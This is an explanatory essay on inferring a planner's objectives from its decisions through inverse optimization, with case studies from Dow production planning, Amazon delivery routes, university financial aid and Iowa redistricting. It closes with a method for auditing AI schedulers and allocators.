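- a procedure that maximizes the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for postponing an inpatient and 0 for anything else;
- a procedure that minimizes the immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Even a sensible explanation of a scheduler's decisions has an opposite that fits them equally well. If the log fits a competent optimizer that puts a low penalty on inpatient delays, it also fits a scheduler that has the reverse preferences and always picks the worst option by its own standard. Observing the scheduler in more environments doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same decisions everywhere.

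Occam's razor may not favour the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any explanation of a policy contains enough information to compute the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The three listed above add only a few lines to a description of the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing a sensible explanation takes little more than two minus signs. A sensible account of a person has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations have low complexity in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, but they only conjecture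 that the sensible one is more complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", because people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes and so must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and recommend finding a minimal set to build into the algorithms.

An auditor of software usually has some of these already. A short list of candidate terms will often exclude a reward for doing whatever the scheduler does. Requiring every delay to count as a cost can exclude the reversed reward. The operator may also be able to show which algorithm the scheduler runs, which would establish the planning procedure. This is impossible for a person. A learned policy is harder to audit because it may resemble the first item on the list, a rule for choosing actions with no reward represented inside it. An auditor can still find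 a behavioural objective for such a policy, but there may be no further fact about what it is optimizing.

The assumptions may not need to be exact. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated agents with eight kinds of irrationality, including short planning horizons and excessive optimism. They used 20 small random decision processes and computed exact posteriors over 64 possible rewards. Treating a systematically biased agent as Boltzmann-rational could give a worse posterior than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. But inference improved when the model assumed the right type of bias, even if it assumed the wrong strength.

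Some biased agents revealed more about their preferences than perfectly rational ones. In a driving example, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, which reveals that preference. When the learner modelled the irrationality correctly, seven of the eight kinds were more informative than perfect rationality at some strength of the bias.

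### Small errors in the behaviour model

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how far a recovered reward can be from the true one when the behaviour model is slightly wrong. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the rankings are exact opposites. If the observed policy differs even slightly from the one the model implies, the distance can be arbitrarily close to 1. This holds for any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann choice. A slightly wrong discount factor or transition probability can produce a distance of about 0.5, meaning the two rewards have little in common.

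The first result is easiest to see with a planner that is almost indifferent. If it chooses L 50.1% of the time and the auditor estimates 49.9%, the auditor infers the opposite preference. The distance doesn't depend on how strong the preference is, so this small error counts as a complete reversal.

The discount-factor result comes from potential shaping. In the earlier example, L gives a reward of 1, while R gives 0 and leads to state B. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 but the auditor assumes 0.91. If the auditor's reward adds 910 for choosing R and −1,000 for leaving B, the two additions appear to cancel, because 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0. L still appears to be better by 1, so the altered reward fits the log perfectly. But at the true discount factor, R is worth 910 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 10, so a planner using the recovered reward would choose R, the wrong action. With a larger shaping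 term, a smaller error in the discount factor is enough to cause this.

Hong and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. They too show that a small error in the behaviour model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward, but their construction changes the agent's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the average discrepancy between the true and assumed policies. Roughly, the condition means that raising the reward for an action never makes the agent return to an alternative it had already abandoned. In simulated grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, small discrepancies generally caused only small reward errors, including with demonstrations from real people.

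Skalse and Abate object that this result assumes the data determine a single reward, which is rarely true, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds. They add that two rewards can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders. The disagreement matters less if the auditor has a short list of candidate terms, because the list can exclude shaped rewards like the one in the discount-factor example. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may weaken their negative results, but only if the true reward is among those allowed.

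### Planners with unusual time preferences

Exponential discounting is an assumption about behaviour. People often seem closer to *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example with k = 1. The rewards are −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 for the benefit one step later. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent would prefer to go home.

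The same reward can therefore lead to three different policies. A *resolute* agent follows its original plan, buying the membership and exercising. A *naïve* agent buys it but goes home, because it does not foresee its change of preference. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the change and never buys. An auditor who knows the discount function but not the agent's type can easily infer the wrong reward.

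Machine planners often have a related feature, a fixed planning horizon. Suppose the hospital's scheduler plans for today and the next two days, weights each day equally, and replans every morning. Its objective penalizes an overtime shift as much as three days of backlog. Clearing the backlog today would save only two days of backlog within the horizon, so the scheduler never uses overtime. An auditor who assumed an unlimited horizon and a discount factor of 0.9 would conclude that the objective penalizes an overtime shift at least as much as nine days of backlog. An auditor who knew the real horizon would conclude only that it penalizes the shift at least as much as two days of backlog.

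Skalse and Abate analyse processes that are certain to end, and they include fixed horizons. They prove that, without restrictions on the reward, even complete knowledge of a policy can leave the reward too ambiguous to predict behaviour under a different discount function. This is possible in almost every environment if the two discount functions weight the next step differently relative to the present. If they differ only further ahead, as when an operator extends a horizon from seven days to thirty, it happens in at least some environments.

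A software planner's horizon or discount factor may be written in a configuration file. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that engineers often choose the discount factor as a tuning parameter, partly because discounting makes the calculations converge. A low value therefore gives auditors only weak evidence that the operator cares little about the future.

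### Matching the model to the machine

The Boltzmann formula literally describes some machine planners. In soft Q-learning, which Rawat and Rust describe, engineers add an entropy bonus to the reward so that the system keeps trying different actions. If training converges and the operator keeps using the random policy, the system's choices follow the maximum-causal-entropy version of the formula. The training settings also give β, so the auditor can recover differences in value on the scale of the training reward.

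Other planners explore in a way that hides those differences. An *ε-greedy* policy usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but occasionally takes another at random. Suppose it has three options, and chooses the best 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. An auditor who assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 would conclude that both alternatives are worse than the best by ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9, even if one is almost as good as the best and the other is disastrous.

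A planner may also still be learning while the auditor collects data. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, compare two kinds of learner. The first is a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. By watching it, an observer can eventually learn to act almost as well as it does, but no method can guarantee recovering the sizes of the rewards. The second makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that converge to the truth. If β is known, the observer can recover this learner's rewards up to a constant from its long-run choice frequencies. An auditor who knows only that a planner improves with experience therefore cannot assume that its choice frequencies show how strong its preferences are.

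Heuristics cause a different problem, because their mistakes are systematic. A scheduler that considers patients in alphabetical order and stops at the first acceptable schedule may keep delaying the same people. Boltzmann inference would attribute these delays to the reward. An auditor who suspects such a rule can include it in the behaviour model or submit the same patients in a different order.

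For a solver that stops early, a limit on the loss may work better than a probability for each mistake. Operators often set a solver to stop once it has proved that a schedule is within some percentage of the best. If the allocator's tolerance is 10%, any weights under which both (8, 2) and (7, 3) score at least 90% of the best possible score are consistent with the log. The ratio w₁/w₂ could then be anywhere between about 0.77 and 6, so the auditor can't tell which department the allocator favours. The Boltzmann fit to the same log favoured the first department, but only because of its assumption about how an indifferent planner would behave.

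If the solver stops at a time limit without a proven tolerance, there is no such bound on the loss. An auditor who can obtain the same solver and settings can run it on the logged instances under different candidate weights, with the same time limit and comparable hardware. The weights that reproduce the logged decisions, including the mistakes, remain possible. This requires many runs, and a small difference in computing speed could change where the solver stops.

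## What has inverse optimization recovered from real planners and institutions?

Researchers who simulate a planner choose its objective, so they can compare it with the one they recover. For example, in *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) set how cautious a simulated power grid operator was and then estimated that caution. Nobody can look up the true weights of a factory planner or a university, so studies of real decisions have to rely on forecasts or on asking the people involved to check the objectives they recover.

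### Production plans at Dow

Dixit and colleagues used both checks in their study of planners at a Dow Chemical plant that makes eight products. They had 70 past plans, each covering 200 time periods. They fitted the weights to 50 plans and tested them on the other 20, repeating this for five random splits. The log records what the planners intended, which isn't always what the plant produced. Planners revise their plans regularly as orders arrive, so the plant carries out only the first few periods of each plan.

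An interview with a planner produced seven candidate terms. One was the cost of holding stock. Four penalized stock below or above a desired range, with separate penalties for the start and end of a production run. The last two penalized production cycles of irregular length and gaps in production. Dixit and colleagues left out some goals specific to Dow's business for confidentiality. They also rescaled the terms to make their weights comparable.

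The researchers minimized the suboptimality loss with a cutting-plane method, adding a penalty that pushes unimportant weights to zero. The weight on holding cost was zero. Penalties for too little stock had much larger weights than penalties for too much, and the weights on irregular cycles and production gaps were also fairly large. On the test plans, the seven-term model forecast stock levels more accurately than a model without the cycle and gap terms. A model with holding cost alone did worst, because its plans held far less stock than the planners' did. Dixit and colleagues think 50 plans were enough because they already knew the constraints and only had to learn the weights.

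The weight of zero means that holding cost explained nothing beyond what the other six terms already did, so an auditor shouldn't conclude that Dow ignores it. An expert planner at Dow confirmed that planners never calculate holding costs when they make a plan, but added that these costs still matter. Planners control stock through the desired ranges, and they keep cycles regular partly to avoid the cost of overly long ones.

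### Asking an expert about the weights

Dixit and colleagues turned their results into eleven hypotheses and asked the expert about each one.

| Hypothesis | Expert's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Planners do not directly consider holding costs | True |
| 2. Avoiding too little stock matters more than avoiding too much | True |
| 3. Stock at the end of a run matters more than at the start | False |
| 4. Regular cycles are important | True |
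| 5. Planners strongly want to avoid downtime | True |
| 6. Planners carefully balance production gaps against stock levels | False |
| 7. Planners care less about the later periods of a plan | True |
| 8. Avoiding low stock matters more in early periods | True |
| 9. Regular cycles matter more in later periods | True |
| 10. Stock at the start of a run matters more than at the end | True |
| 11. Planners focus on some products more than others | True |

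The third hypothesis came from the seven-term model, which put more weight on low stock at the end of a run than at its start. The expert said planners look at both, but that the start matters more, if anything, because they can still change the end when they update the plan.

That model used the same weights for all 200 periods. Its forecasts were less accurate for later periods, so Dixit and colleagues also fitted a model with separate weights for each quarter of the plan. In the new model, low stock at the start of a run had the larger weight instead, especially in the early periods.

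The reversal probably happened because priorities change during a plan. Early periods have to meet actual orders, so running short is serious. Later periods depend on forecasts, and regular cycles matter more because they help cope with uncertain demand. A single set of weights has to compromise between the two. With seven goals, that compromise can reverse an order that holds throughout the plan, because an error in one weight can partly offset an error in another. This can't happen with only two goals. The original model's predictions were reasonably good, so an auditor who checked only the predictions could have reported the wrong priority.

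The other rejected hypothesis was that planners would sometimes accept a production gap to keep stock within its range. It was based on the weight on gaps, which was lower than the weights on low stock. The expert said that planners almost never create gaps deliberately. But the plans did contain a few short gaps, and the method assigned a moderate penalty because a very high one would have made those plans look badly suboptimal. Dixit and colleagues suspect that the gaps had outside causes missing from their model, but they could not confirm this.

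Nine of the eleven hypotheses were correct, but some were easy to get right. Hypotheses 3 and 10 are opposites, so the expert was unlikely to reject both. Hypotheses 4 and 5 are only claims that two goals matter, and a planner had already named both in the first interview. Hypotheses 1, 8 and 9 are better evidence because they don't follow from the list of goals.

The check also relied on one expert, who judged the results after the researchers had worked out what the weights might mean. People can easily find a good reason for a plausible statement after hearing it. The paper doesn't specify whether this expert was the planner who had supplied the candidate terms. The two rejections suggest that the expert wasn't simply being agreeable, but asking several planners to rank the goals before seeing any results would have been a stronger test.

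The expert agreed that some products matter more than others, but Dow did not reveal whether the recovered weights for individual products were right. Dixit and colleagues point out that a high penalty for low stock of a product might mean that the product is important or that Dow's forecasts for it are usually too low.

Several planners produced the 70 plans, but the researchers treated them as one decision-maker. If one Dow planner cared most about avoiding shortages and another about keeping cycles regular, the pooled weights might describe neither planner. Ahmadi, Dai and Ghobadi (2022) note in *You Are What You Eat* that inverse optimization usually assumes a single objective behind all the observations. Their method, which they applied to people's diets, instead sorts decisions into groups and estimates an objective for each group.

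### What happens when a goal or rule is missing

An interview can miss things that planners do out of habit or don't think to mention. In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested what such an omission does to the other weights. They simulated a planner who divides 15 products among three facilities to maximize total return, but never makes more than five products at any one facility. The candidate terms were total return and two related measures, based on each product's return per unit and on the amount produced.

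The researchers first gave the model a list of possible rules, each limiting a facility to some number of products, and estimated a reward for following each rule. With 500 training examples, the method found large rewards for the five-product limit at all three facilities. It gave total return a weight of 48.80 and the other two terms 1.00 each. When the researchers left out the rules, all three weights were 1.00, so they no longer revealed the planner's real goal.

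The two related measures played no part in the simulated planner's objective, so 1.00 was probably the smallest weight the method allowed. Halving every weight also halves the suboptimality loss, so if no combination of weights explains the decisions well, the method can reduce the loss by making all the weights as small as possible. The three equal weights here meant that the method had failed, not that the planner had balanced priorities.

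An auditor would have noticed this failure, because the model without rules also forecast poorly whenever the limit on products was strict. Some omissions don't make forecasts worse, because the missing term always varies with a term in the model, as age did with inpatient status in the hospital's log. Suppose the allocator values both departments' work equally, at 1 per hour, but subtracts 0.6 for every hour given to the second department because that department's machines use more electricity. An hour for the second department is then worth 0.4, and the resulting ratio of 2.5 fits all three of the allocator's earlier choices. An auditor who left out electricity would wrongly conclude that the allocator favours the first department's work.

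The size of the distortion depends on how closely the missing term correlates with the ones in the model. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) examines a similar problem in psychology, where researchers estimate the weight people give to background probabilities. A perfectly calibrated person should have a weight of 1, but if the researcher omits a related term, the same person gets a weight of about 0.33 in one set of test questions and a negative weight in a subset of them. The paper uses regression, but its lesson about omitted terms also applies to inverse optimization. An auditor who sees a weight change between two sets of test instances should consider a missing term before concluding that the planner's priorities changed.

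A term with slightly the wrong formula does less harm. In another simulation, Holani and colleagues modelled a planner who assigns five workers to ten shifts. The planner's preference for staffing at different times of day followed a sine wave, but the researchers fitted a polynomial. The planner also respected one worker's wish to avoid late shifts, but only when demand was low. The fitted model allowed for such wishes without specifying which worker had one or when the planner would ignore it. The method recovered the general pattern of both preferences, though not their exact values. The observed schedules were on average within 0.11% of optimal under the recovered objective, but the predicted schedules differed from them by 5.54%.

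### Delivery routes

Holani and colleagues also studied real decisions, using a public Amazon dataset of routes that delivery drivers followed in several US cities. They trained their models on 6,112 routes and tested them on 3,072 others. The drivers often didn't take the shortest route, and tended to finish one group of neighbouring zones before moving on to the next. The researchers therefore added two rules that reward this behaviour, one for small groups of zones and one for larger groups. The score below measures the difference between predicted and actual routes, with zero being a perfect match.

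| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Distances only | 0.0633 |
| Two grouping rules and distances | 0.0573 |
| Learned travel costs, no rules | 0.0571 |
| Two grouping rules and learned travel costs | 0.0533 |

The two middle models forecast almost equally well but explain the drivers' behaviour differently. In one, drivers like to finish a group of zones before moving on. In the other, they only have unusual views about the cost of travel between particular zones. The forecasting score can't show which explanation is right, so the researchers counted how often each predicted route moved from one group to another. With learned costs alone, the predicted routes crossed between the larger groups at least 24% more often than the drivers did. With the rules, the number of crossings was within 4% of the real number. When overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between two explanations, an auditor could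 likewise check how well each one reproduces a specific pattern in the decisions.

Adding a third rule, for even larger groups, fitted the training routes slightly better but worsened the test score from 0.0573 to 0.0576. The routes also don't show why drivers stay within a group. Drivers may prefer to work that way, or the way the van was loaded may make it easier.

### Financial aid at American colleges

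In *Revealing Objectives in University Financial Aid*, Bara (2025) estimated the priorities of 3,130 American colleges and universities from data for 2021–22. The four candidate goals were giving aid to many students, directing it to students in need, gaining prestige and controlling costs. Private nonprofit institutions put 54.8% of the weight on prestige and awarded an average of $23,155 per student. Public universities put 59.7% on reaching many students, usually with smaller awards. Bara concludes that institutions often use aid to improve their reputation rather than to expand access.

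Revenue is a plausible goal missing from that list. *The Shifting Role of Institutional Aid*, published by NACAC, an association of college admissions counsellors, describes how colleges use merit awards to attract strong applicants and also out-of-state students, who often pay higher tuition. Bosshardt, Lichtenstein and colleagues (2010) modelled how a private college can set its aid to maximize tuition revenue after discounts.

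Suppose a college charges $40,000 and offers a strong applicant $15,000 in aid. If the student would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the college gains $25,000 in tuition. A researcher whose model omits revenue could attribute the award to prestige, because the student has good grades. The researcher could also take the $15,000 as evidence that the college cares little about costs, even if it made the offer because it needed the money. The high weight on prestige may partly reflect the college's efforts to raise revenue. To separate the two motives, a researcher could compare colleges of similar standing that depend on tuition to different degrees, or interview the staff who set the awards, as Dixit and colleagues interviewed staff at Dow.

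### Two maps of Iowa

In Iowa, the dispute was about whether politicians had chosen a congressional district map for partisan advantage. The state has 99 counties and four districts, and a district can't split a county. In 2021 the legislature rejected the first proposed map and approved the second. Smith (2025) reports in *Critical Approaches to Inverse Optimization and Other Algorithmic Technologies* that the legislature cited the second map's better population balance, but that this map also produced one more Republican seat at the next election than the first would have.

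Smith and Boutilier analysed both maps with three possible terms in the objective. The first, population imbalance, is the largest difference between a district's population and an equal share of the state's population, as a fraction of that share. The second is the total length of the district boundaries, which is shorter when districts are compact. The third is the *efficiency gap*, the difference between the two parties' wasted votes as a share of all votes. A vote is wasted if it goes to a losing candidate or to a winner who already has the half needed to win.

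| | Rejected map | Accepted map | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest population difference | 63 people | 53 people | −16% |
| Total district perimeter | 2,772 miles | 2,938 miles | +6% |
| Efficiency gap, in favour of Republicans | 0.088 | 0.416 | +372% |
| Recovered weight on population | 0.933 | 1 | |
| Recovered weight on perimeter | 0.055 | 0 | |
| Recovered weight on efficiency gap | 0.011 | 0 | |

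The accepted map therefore improved the population balance by ten people, in districts of almost 800,000, while the efficiency gap grew several times larger. The 372% figure may be too high. If turnout was the same everywhere, Smith and Boutilier's district vote shares imply a gap of about 0.17 for the rejected map and an increase of roughly 145%. Either way, the change comes mainly from one seat. By 2020 presidential votes, Democrats had a majority in one district of the rejected map and in none of the accepted map's districts, although they came within a percentage point of half in two of them.

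Smith and Boutilier repeated the analysis, replacing the efficiency gap with a term that rewards a Republican advantage. The weight on this term was zero for both maps. They conclude that the results support the hypothesis that nobody intentionally drew the accepted map to help Republicans, but they also question whether such a small gain in population balance justified the harm to other democratic values.

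The weights are hard to interpret because the terms have very different scales, so a weight of 0.933 doesn't mean that population balance accounted for 93% of the decision. Population imbalance is less than 0.0001 for both maps, while the efficiency gap can be thousands of times larger. Under the rejected map's weights, one percentage point of efficiency gap counts as much as a population difference of about 94 people.

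The calculation was also approximate. Considering every possible map would have taken too long, so Smith and Boutilier merged neighbouring counties to create 64 simplified versions of the state. The rejected map scored better than any map these versions allowed, which shows that the search had missed at least one good map. In 40 simulated cases, the weights from 64 simplified versions were typically a distance of 0.23 from the exact ones. The weights for the two Iowa maps are only 0.09 apart, so the approximation might account for that gap.

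The conclusion also depends on treating population balance as a goal. Smith and Boutilier note that the ALARM Project, which simulates possible district maps, treats it as a constraint and allows differences of up to 0.5%, or nearly 4,000 people per district. Compared with those simulated maps, the accepted map's efficiency gap is unusual enough to suggest gerrymandering. Both calculations may be correct, but they use different standards for which alternative maps were acceptable.

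None of this can establish what the people involved intended. According to the Iowa Legislature's *Redistricting General Assembly and Congressional Districts* (2011), state law prohibits using party registration and past election results to draw districts. A later edition explains that a state agency prepares the maps and delivers them to the legislature. The agency could therefore have drawn a map that helped one party without trying to, and the legislature could have approved it because it helped that party. Smith describes the priorities that a map "enacts", which avoids attributing them to anyone.

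The inverse analysis compares each map with many others that the agency could have drawn, whereas the legislature saw one map, rejected it, and then approved another. The second map had a better population balance and a larger Republican advantage, so legislators who cared only about balance could have voted the same way as those who cared only about their party. Their choice would have been more informative if the better-balanced map had favoured the Democrats.

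## Can inverse optimization audit AI schedulers and allocators?

Inverse optimization suits AI systems that repeatedly solve the same kind of problem under constraints an auditor can write down. Some of these systems match drivers with riders, place computing jobs on machines or draw up shifts. Others work inside AI products. Dong's examples are choosing which notifications to send when each user should receive only a few, and deciding how much computation to spend on each question when the total is limited. Dong translated these systems into optimization problems to analyse them, but the systems may not solve those problems. An auditor who writes a forward problem for a learned system is making the same kind of translation, and so can recover only a behavioural objective.

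No published study appears to have used inverse optimization to audit a deployed AI scheduler. The Dow study used a suitable method but applied it to human planners. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) audited Uber's automated system for allocating and paying for work, but it measured outcomes for drivers and did not estimate the system's objective.

### What an auditor can read and what remains to infer

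Many schedulers are ordinary solvers with a private objective. Ride-hailing companies typically collect requests and available drivers for a short time, then match them all at once. According to *GenMatch* (2026), DiDi's deployed dispatcher calculates a weight for each possible pairing of a driver and an order, then finds the best overall set of pairings with a standard algorithm. DiDi's engineers can read the formula for the weights. An outsider knows the main constraint, that a driver can take only one order at a time, but has to infer the weights from the matches.

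Every pairing has its own weight, so an auditor can't estimate the weights one by one. The auditor can instead write each weight as a sum of features, such as pickup time, and compare the actual matches with possible swaps. If the dispatcher sends driver A to rider 1 and driver B to rider 2, then exchanging the two riders must not raise the total weight. Suppose the actual matches need 12 minutes of driving to the pickup points and the exchanged ones would need only 9. Something else about the actual matches must then make up for the three extra minutes.

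Swaps like this can't reveal a term that depends only on the driver, such as a penalty for often rejecting offers. A and B both get an order either way, so the term cancels. The penalty affects the assignment only when one driver gets an order and another gets none, so the auditor needs records of the drivers who were left waiting.

Some machine-discovered rules are easier to read. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best versions. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve produced a new rule for ranking machines in Borg, which assigns jobs to computers in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator built from past workloads, and Google deployed the best one across its fleet. The rule is a simple function that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing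 resources on average, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

An engineer can run such a function on any job and see which machine it picks. But a ranking rule doesn't necessarily contain an objective for the whole data centre, and the simulator's score shows only what the search rewarded. The score may not reflect any longer waits the rule causes for certain jobs. An auditor with the code can generate as many decisions as they like and use them to estimate the trade-offs the rule makes.

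Reading the code can also prevent a wrong inference. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports a machine-discovered method for scheduling database transactions that finished a batch in 34% less time than an existing method. The program first sorts the transactions by how much data they write, from least to most. It then tries each transaction in every position, swaps pairs to improve the result, and checks a few random schedules. An outsider who saw only the schedules might notice that transactions that write more data tend to run late, and conclude that the scheduler gives them low priority. The code shows that the sort is only a way to find a fast schedule.

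A neural network offers no such explanation. *GenMatch* proposes a learned dispatcher that produces the matches directly, and compares it with DiDi's existing dispatcher in simulations of five cities. The operator of such a system can read its training objective, but the trained network may not maximize it, so the network's trade-offs have to be inferred from its decisions.

A language model can also write an optimization problem for a solver. Suppose a manager asks it to share computing time fairly but to remember that the first department has a deadline, and the language model writes "maximize 2x₁ + x₂". Anyone with the file can read the weights, but the file doesn't show why the deadline doubled the first department's weight, or whether the same request would produce 1.5 tomorrow. An auditor can investigate both without inverse optimization, by repeating the request with small changes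 and comparing the files. If the operator kept the schedules but deleted the files, the auditor has to infer the weights from the schedules, and pooling many runs may give an average that no single run used.

### From a log to a tested claim

The auditor first needs a record of each decision with the constraints and inputs that applied at the time. For the allocator, this includes the hours available, each department's limit, the number of processors each job needed, the software version and the reason the solver stopped. Reconstructing these details later is risky, because a machine that works today may have been under repair on the day of the decision.

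The log should also separate the planner's decision from people's responses to it. Some ride-hailing platforms offer an order to several drivers at once, then either give it to the first driver who accepts or wait and pick the highest-scoring driver among those who accept. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (2026) explains that these two rules create different objectives for choosing whom to notify. A list of completed trips mixes the platform's choices with the drivers', so the auditor needs to know which drivers received each offer and which rule applied.

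The auditor next lists candidate terms for the objective. For a dispatcher, these could include the measures that *GenMatch* uses to compare systems, such as the share of orders completed, the average pickup time and the total value of the orders. The list should also include terms that the operator hasn't mentioned or has denied. People affected by the system are a good source of these. One driver who spoke to Binns and colleagues had received no offers after rejecting two, and wondered, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" This suggests adding a driver's recent rejections. Writing the list before estimating anything makes it harder to keep adding terms until the model fits.

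The auditor can then test the stated objective and ask the operator about any feasible decision that would have scored better on it, such as (2, 6) in instance 2 under equal weights. The operator might answer that the second department's machines were down, that the software had overestimated the length of its jobs, or that the first department's work matters more. The auditor can check each answer against other records.

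After this test, the auditor estimates the weights and reports a range for each one. These ranges are only as reliable as the list of constraints.

### A hidden limit that looks like favouritism

Suppose the allocator's operator claims to weigh the departments equally. The allocator chose (8, 2) in instance 1 and (4, 2) in instance 2. An auditor who knows only these choices and the published constraints would conclude that an hour for the first department counts at least twice as much as an hour for the second.

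But suppose the operator also has an undisclosed rule that the second department may never receive more than two hours, x₂ ≤ 2. Under equal weights, (8, 2) and (4, 2) are then the only optimal choices, so the operator's claim is true. However, an auditor could infer nothing about the weights from these choices. The first department gets all the hours it can use and the second gets all that the cap allows, so the allocator never has to trade one department's hours against the other's. It would have made the same choices if it valued the second department's hours a hundred times as highly.

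One clue is that the second department received exactly two hours both times, although no published limit is two hours. An auditor can search a log for repeated values like this before estimating any weights.

In instance 3, the allocator gave the second department six hours, which rules out the cap. With the cap and equal weights, it would have chosen (3, 2). This assumes that the same rules applied in all three instances. If the operator dropped the cap before instance 3, equal weights explain all three choices, since (2, 6) gives more total hours than any other option. The auditor therefore needs to know when the operator changed any rules.

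The auditor can run a more direct test by removing the shortage, for example by giving the allocator 20 hours at an exchange rate of 1. The departments can use only 14 hours between them, so an allocator that assigns any positive value to both departments would give each one all it can use.

| Test | First department favoured 2.5 to 1, no cap | Equal weights, cap of two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Instance 3 | (2, 6) | (3, 2) |
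| 20 hours available | (8, 6) | (8, 2), with ten hours idle |

The test with 20 hours works for any positive weights, so the auditor can run it before estimating them. If the allocator leaves hours unused, the most likely explanations are a hidden limit or a weight of zero on the second department's work.

A safety margin is another kind of hidden constraint. Chan and Kaw point out that a decision can look far from optimal because the planner allowed for uncertainty that the analyst left out. Commercial radiotherapy planning software, for example, can allow for a patient's breathing and for small errors in position. An allocator that kept an hour in reserve in case jobs overran would choose (8, 1) in instance 1, and could again look as if it placed no value on the second department's work.

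Whether a rule counts as a constraint or a preference can also depend on how a programmer wrote it. Programmers often replace a strict limit with a large penalty so the solver still returns a schedule when the rules conflict. A penalty of 1,000 for every hour above two would act as a cap in all of these examples, even though it is part of the objective in the code.

Disclosing the cap wouldn't settle whether the allocator is fair, because an operator can express a priority through a constraint just as well as through a weight. But the auditor can calculate how much the cap reduces the total under the operator's own objective. In instance 1 there is no reduction, since the allocator uses all ten hours with or without the cap. In instance 2 the cap lowers the best total from eight hours to six, so the operator should have a good reason for it.

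### Testing new cases and predicting old ones

If the auditor can submit problems, the simplest test is a pair of problems that differ in one input. To check whether a dispatcher penalizes rejected offers, the auditor could submit a batch of one order and two drivers twice, changing only one driver's record of rejections. If the dispatcher then picks the other driver, it must be using the record. To measure the penalty, the auditor can lengthen the newly chosen driver's trip to the pickup point a minute at a time. If the choice switches back when that trip is four minutes longer than the other driver's, but not at three, the difference in their records is worth between three and four minutes of travel.

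Some tests are unacceptable in a working system. For example, a hospital can't create a shortage of scans for an audit. Gupta and Zhang's method accommodates such restrictions by choosing new instances only from a set the analyst has approved. An auditor can test a copy of the planner more freely, but should first check that it reproduces the logged decisions on some logged cases.

An operator might also treat test cases differently from real ones. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) models this as a contest between a company that manipulates some of the cases and an auditor who chooses which ones to examine. The auditor can make test cases harder to recognize by mixing them with ordinary requests, and can also compare the planner's answers on tests with its logged decisions in similar cases.

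As a final check, the auditor predicts decisions that weren't used in the estimation. These should come from a later period, because a random sample from the same weeks won't reveal a change in the objective. Binns and colleagues' models of Uber drivers' pay show the difference between testing on a random sample and testing on a later period. The researchers measured accuracy with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

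| Data used to fit the model | Year predicted | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2023 | 0.86 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54 |
| 2017 | 2023 | 0.79 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |

Uber introduced a new pricing system in early 2023, and a model fitted to 2022 data failed completely to predict pay in 2023. Binns and colleagues attribute the failure to the new system. But a model fitted to 2017 data still predicted 2023 pay fairly well, so the failure probably also reflects unstable estimates in models with more than 60 variables. An auditor should therefore test models fitted to several earlier periods before concluding that a planner's objective has changed. If it has, the auditor needs to split the log at the date of the change or fit a model whose weights can change over time, like the one in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*.

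Auditors also need to compare the predictions with a simple baseline, such as assuming that the allocator will repeat yesterday's decision. If the baseline is just as accurate, accurate predictions are little evidence for the estimated weights. The most useful held-out cases are those where the stated and estimated objectives lead to different predictions.

### Approximate solvers, rolling plans and unseen inputs

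As in the earlier example with a 10% tolerance, more weights fit the log if the solver may stop before it reaches the best answer. The table compares how a 5% tolerance and a hidden cap affect the possible ratios of the first department's weight to the second's:

| Assumption | Ratio after instances 1 and 2 | Ratio after all three |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver, no hidden constraints | At least 2 | 2 to 3 |
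| Solver within 5% of optimal, no hidden constraints | At least 1.76 | 1.76 to 3.71 |
| Exact solver, cap of two hours lifted before instance 3 | Any | At most 3 |

The tolerance widens the range, but not enough to include the equal weights the operator claims. To include them, it would have to allow the solver an answer 25% below the best in instance 2. The temporary cap does make equal weights possible, so in this example the auditor would gain more from checking the history of the operator's rules than from finding out exactly how the solver works.

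Schedulers that replan frequently are hard to audit for a different reason, because a choice that looks poor now may leave better options for later. Suppose a ride request scores 10 with driver P and 9 with driver Q, and a request in the next cycle will score 8 with P but 2 with Q. Sending P first leaves Q for the second request and totals 12, while sending Q first totals 17. An auditor who looked only at the first cycle would count the choice of Q as a mistake or as evidence of a hidden preference for that driver.

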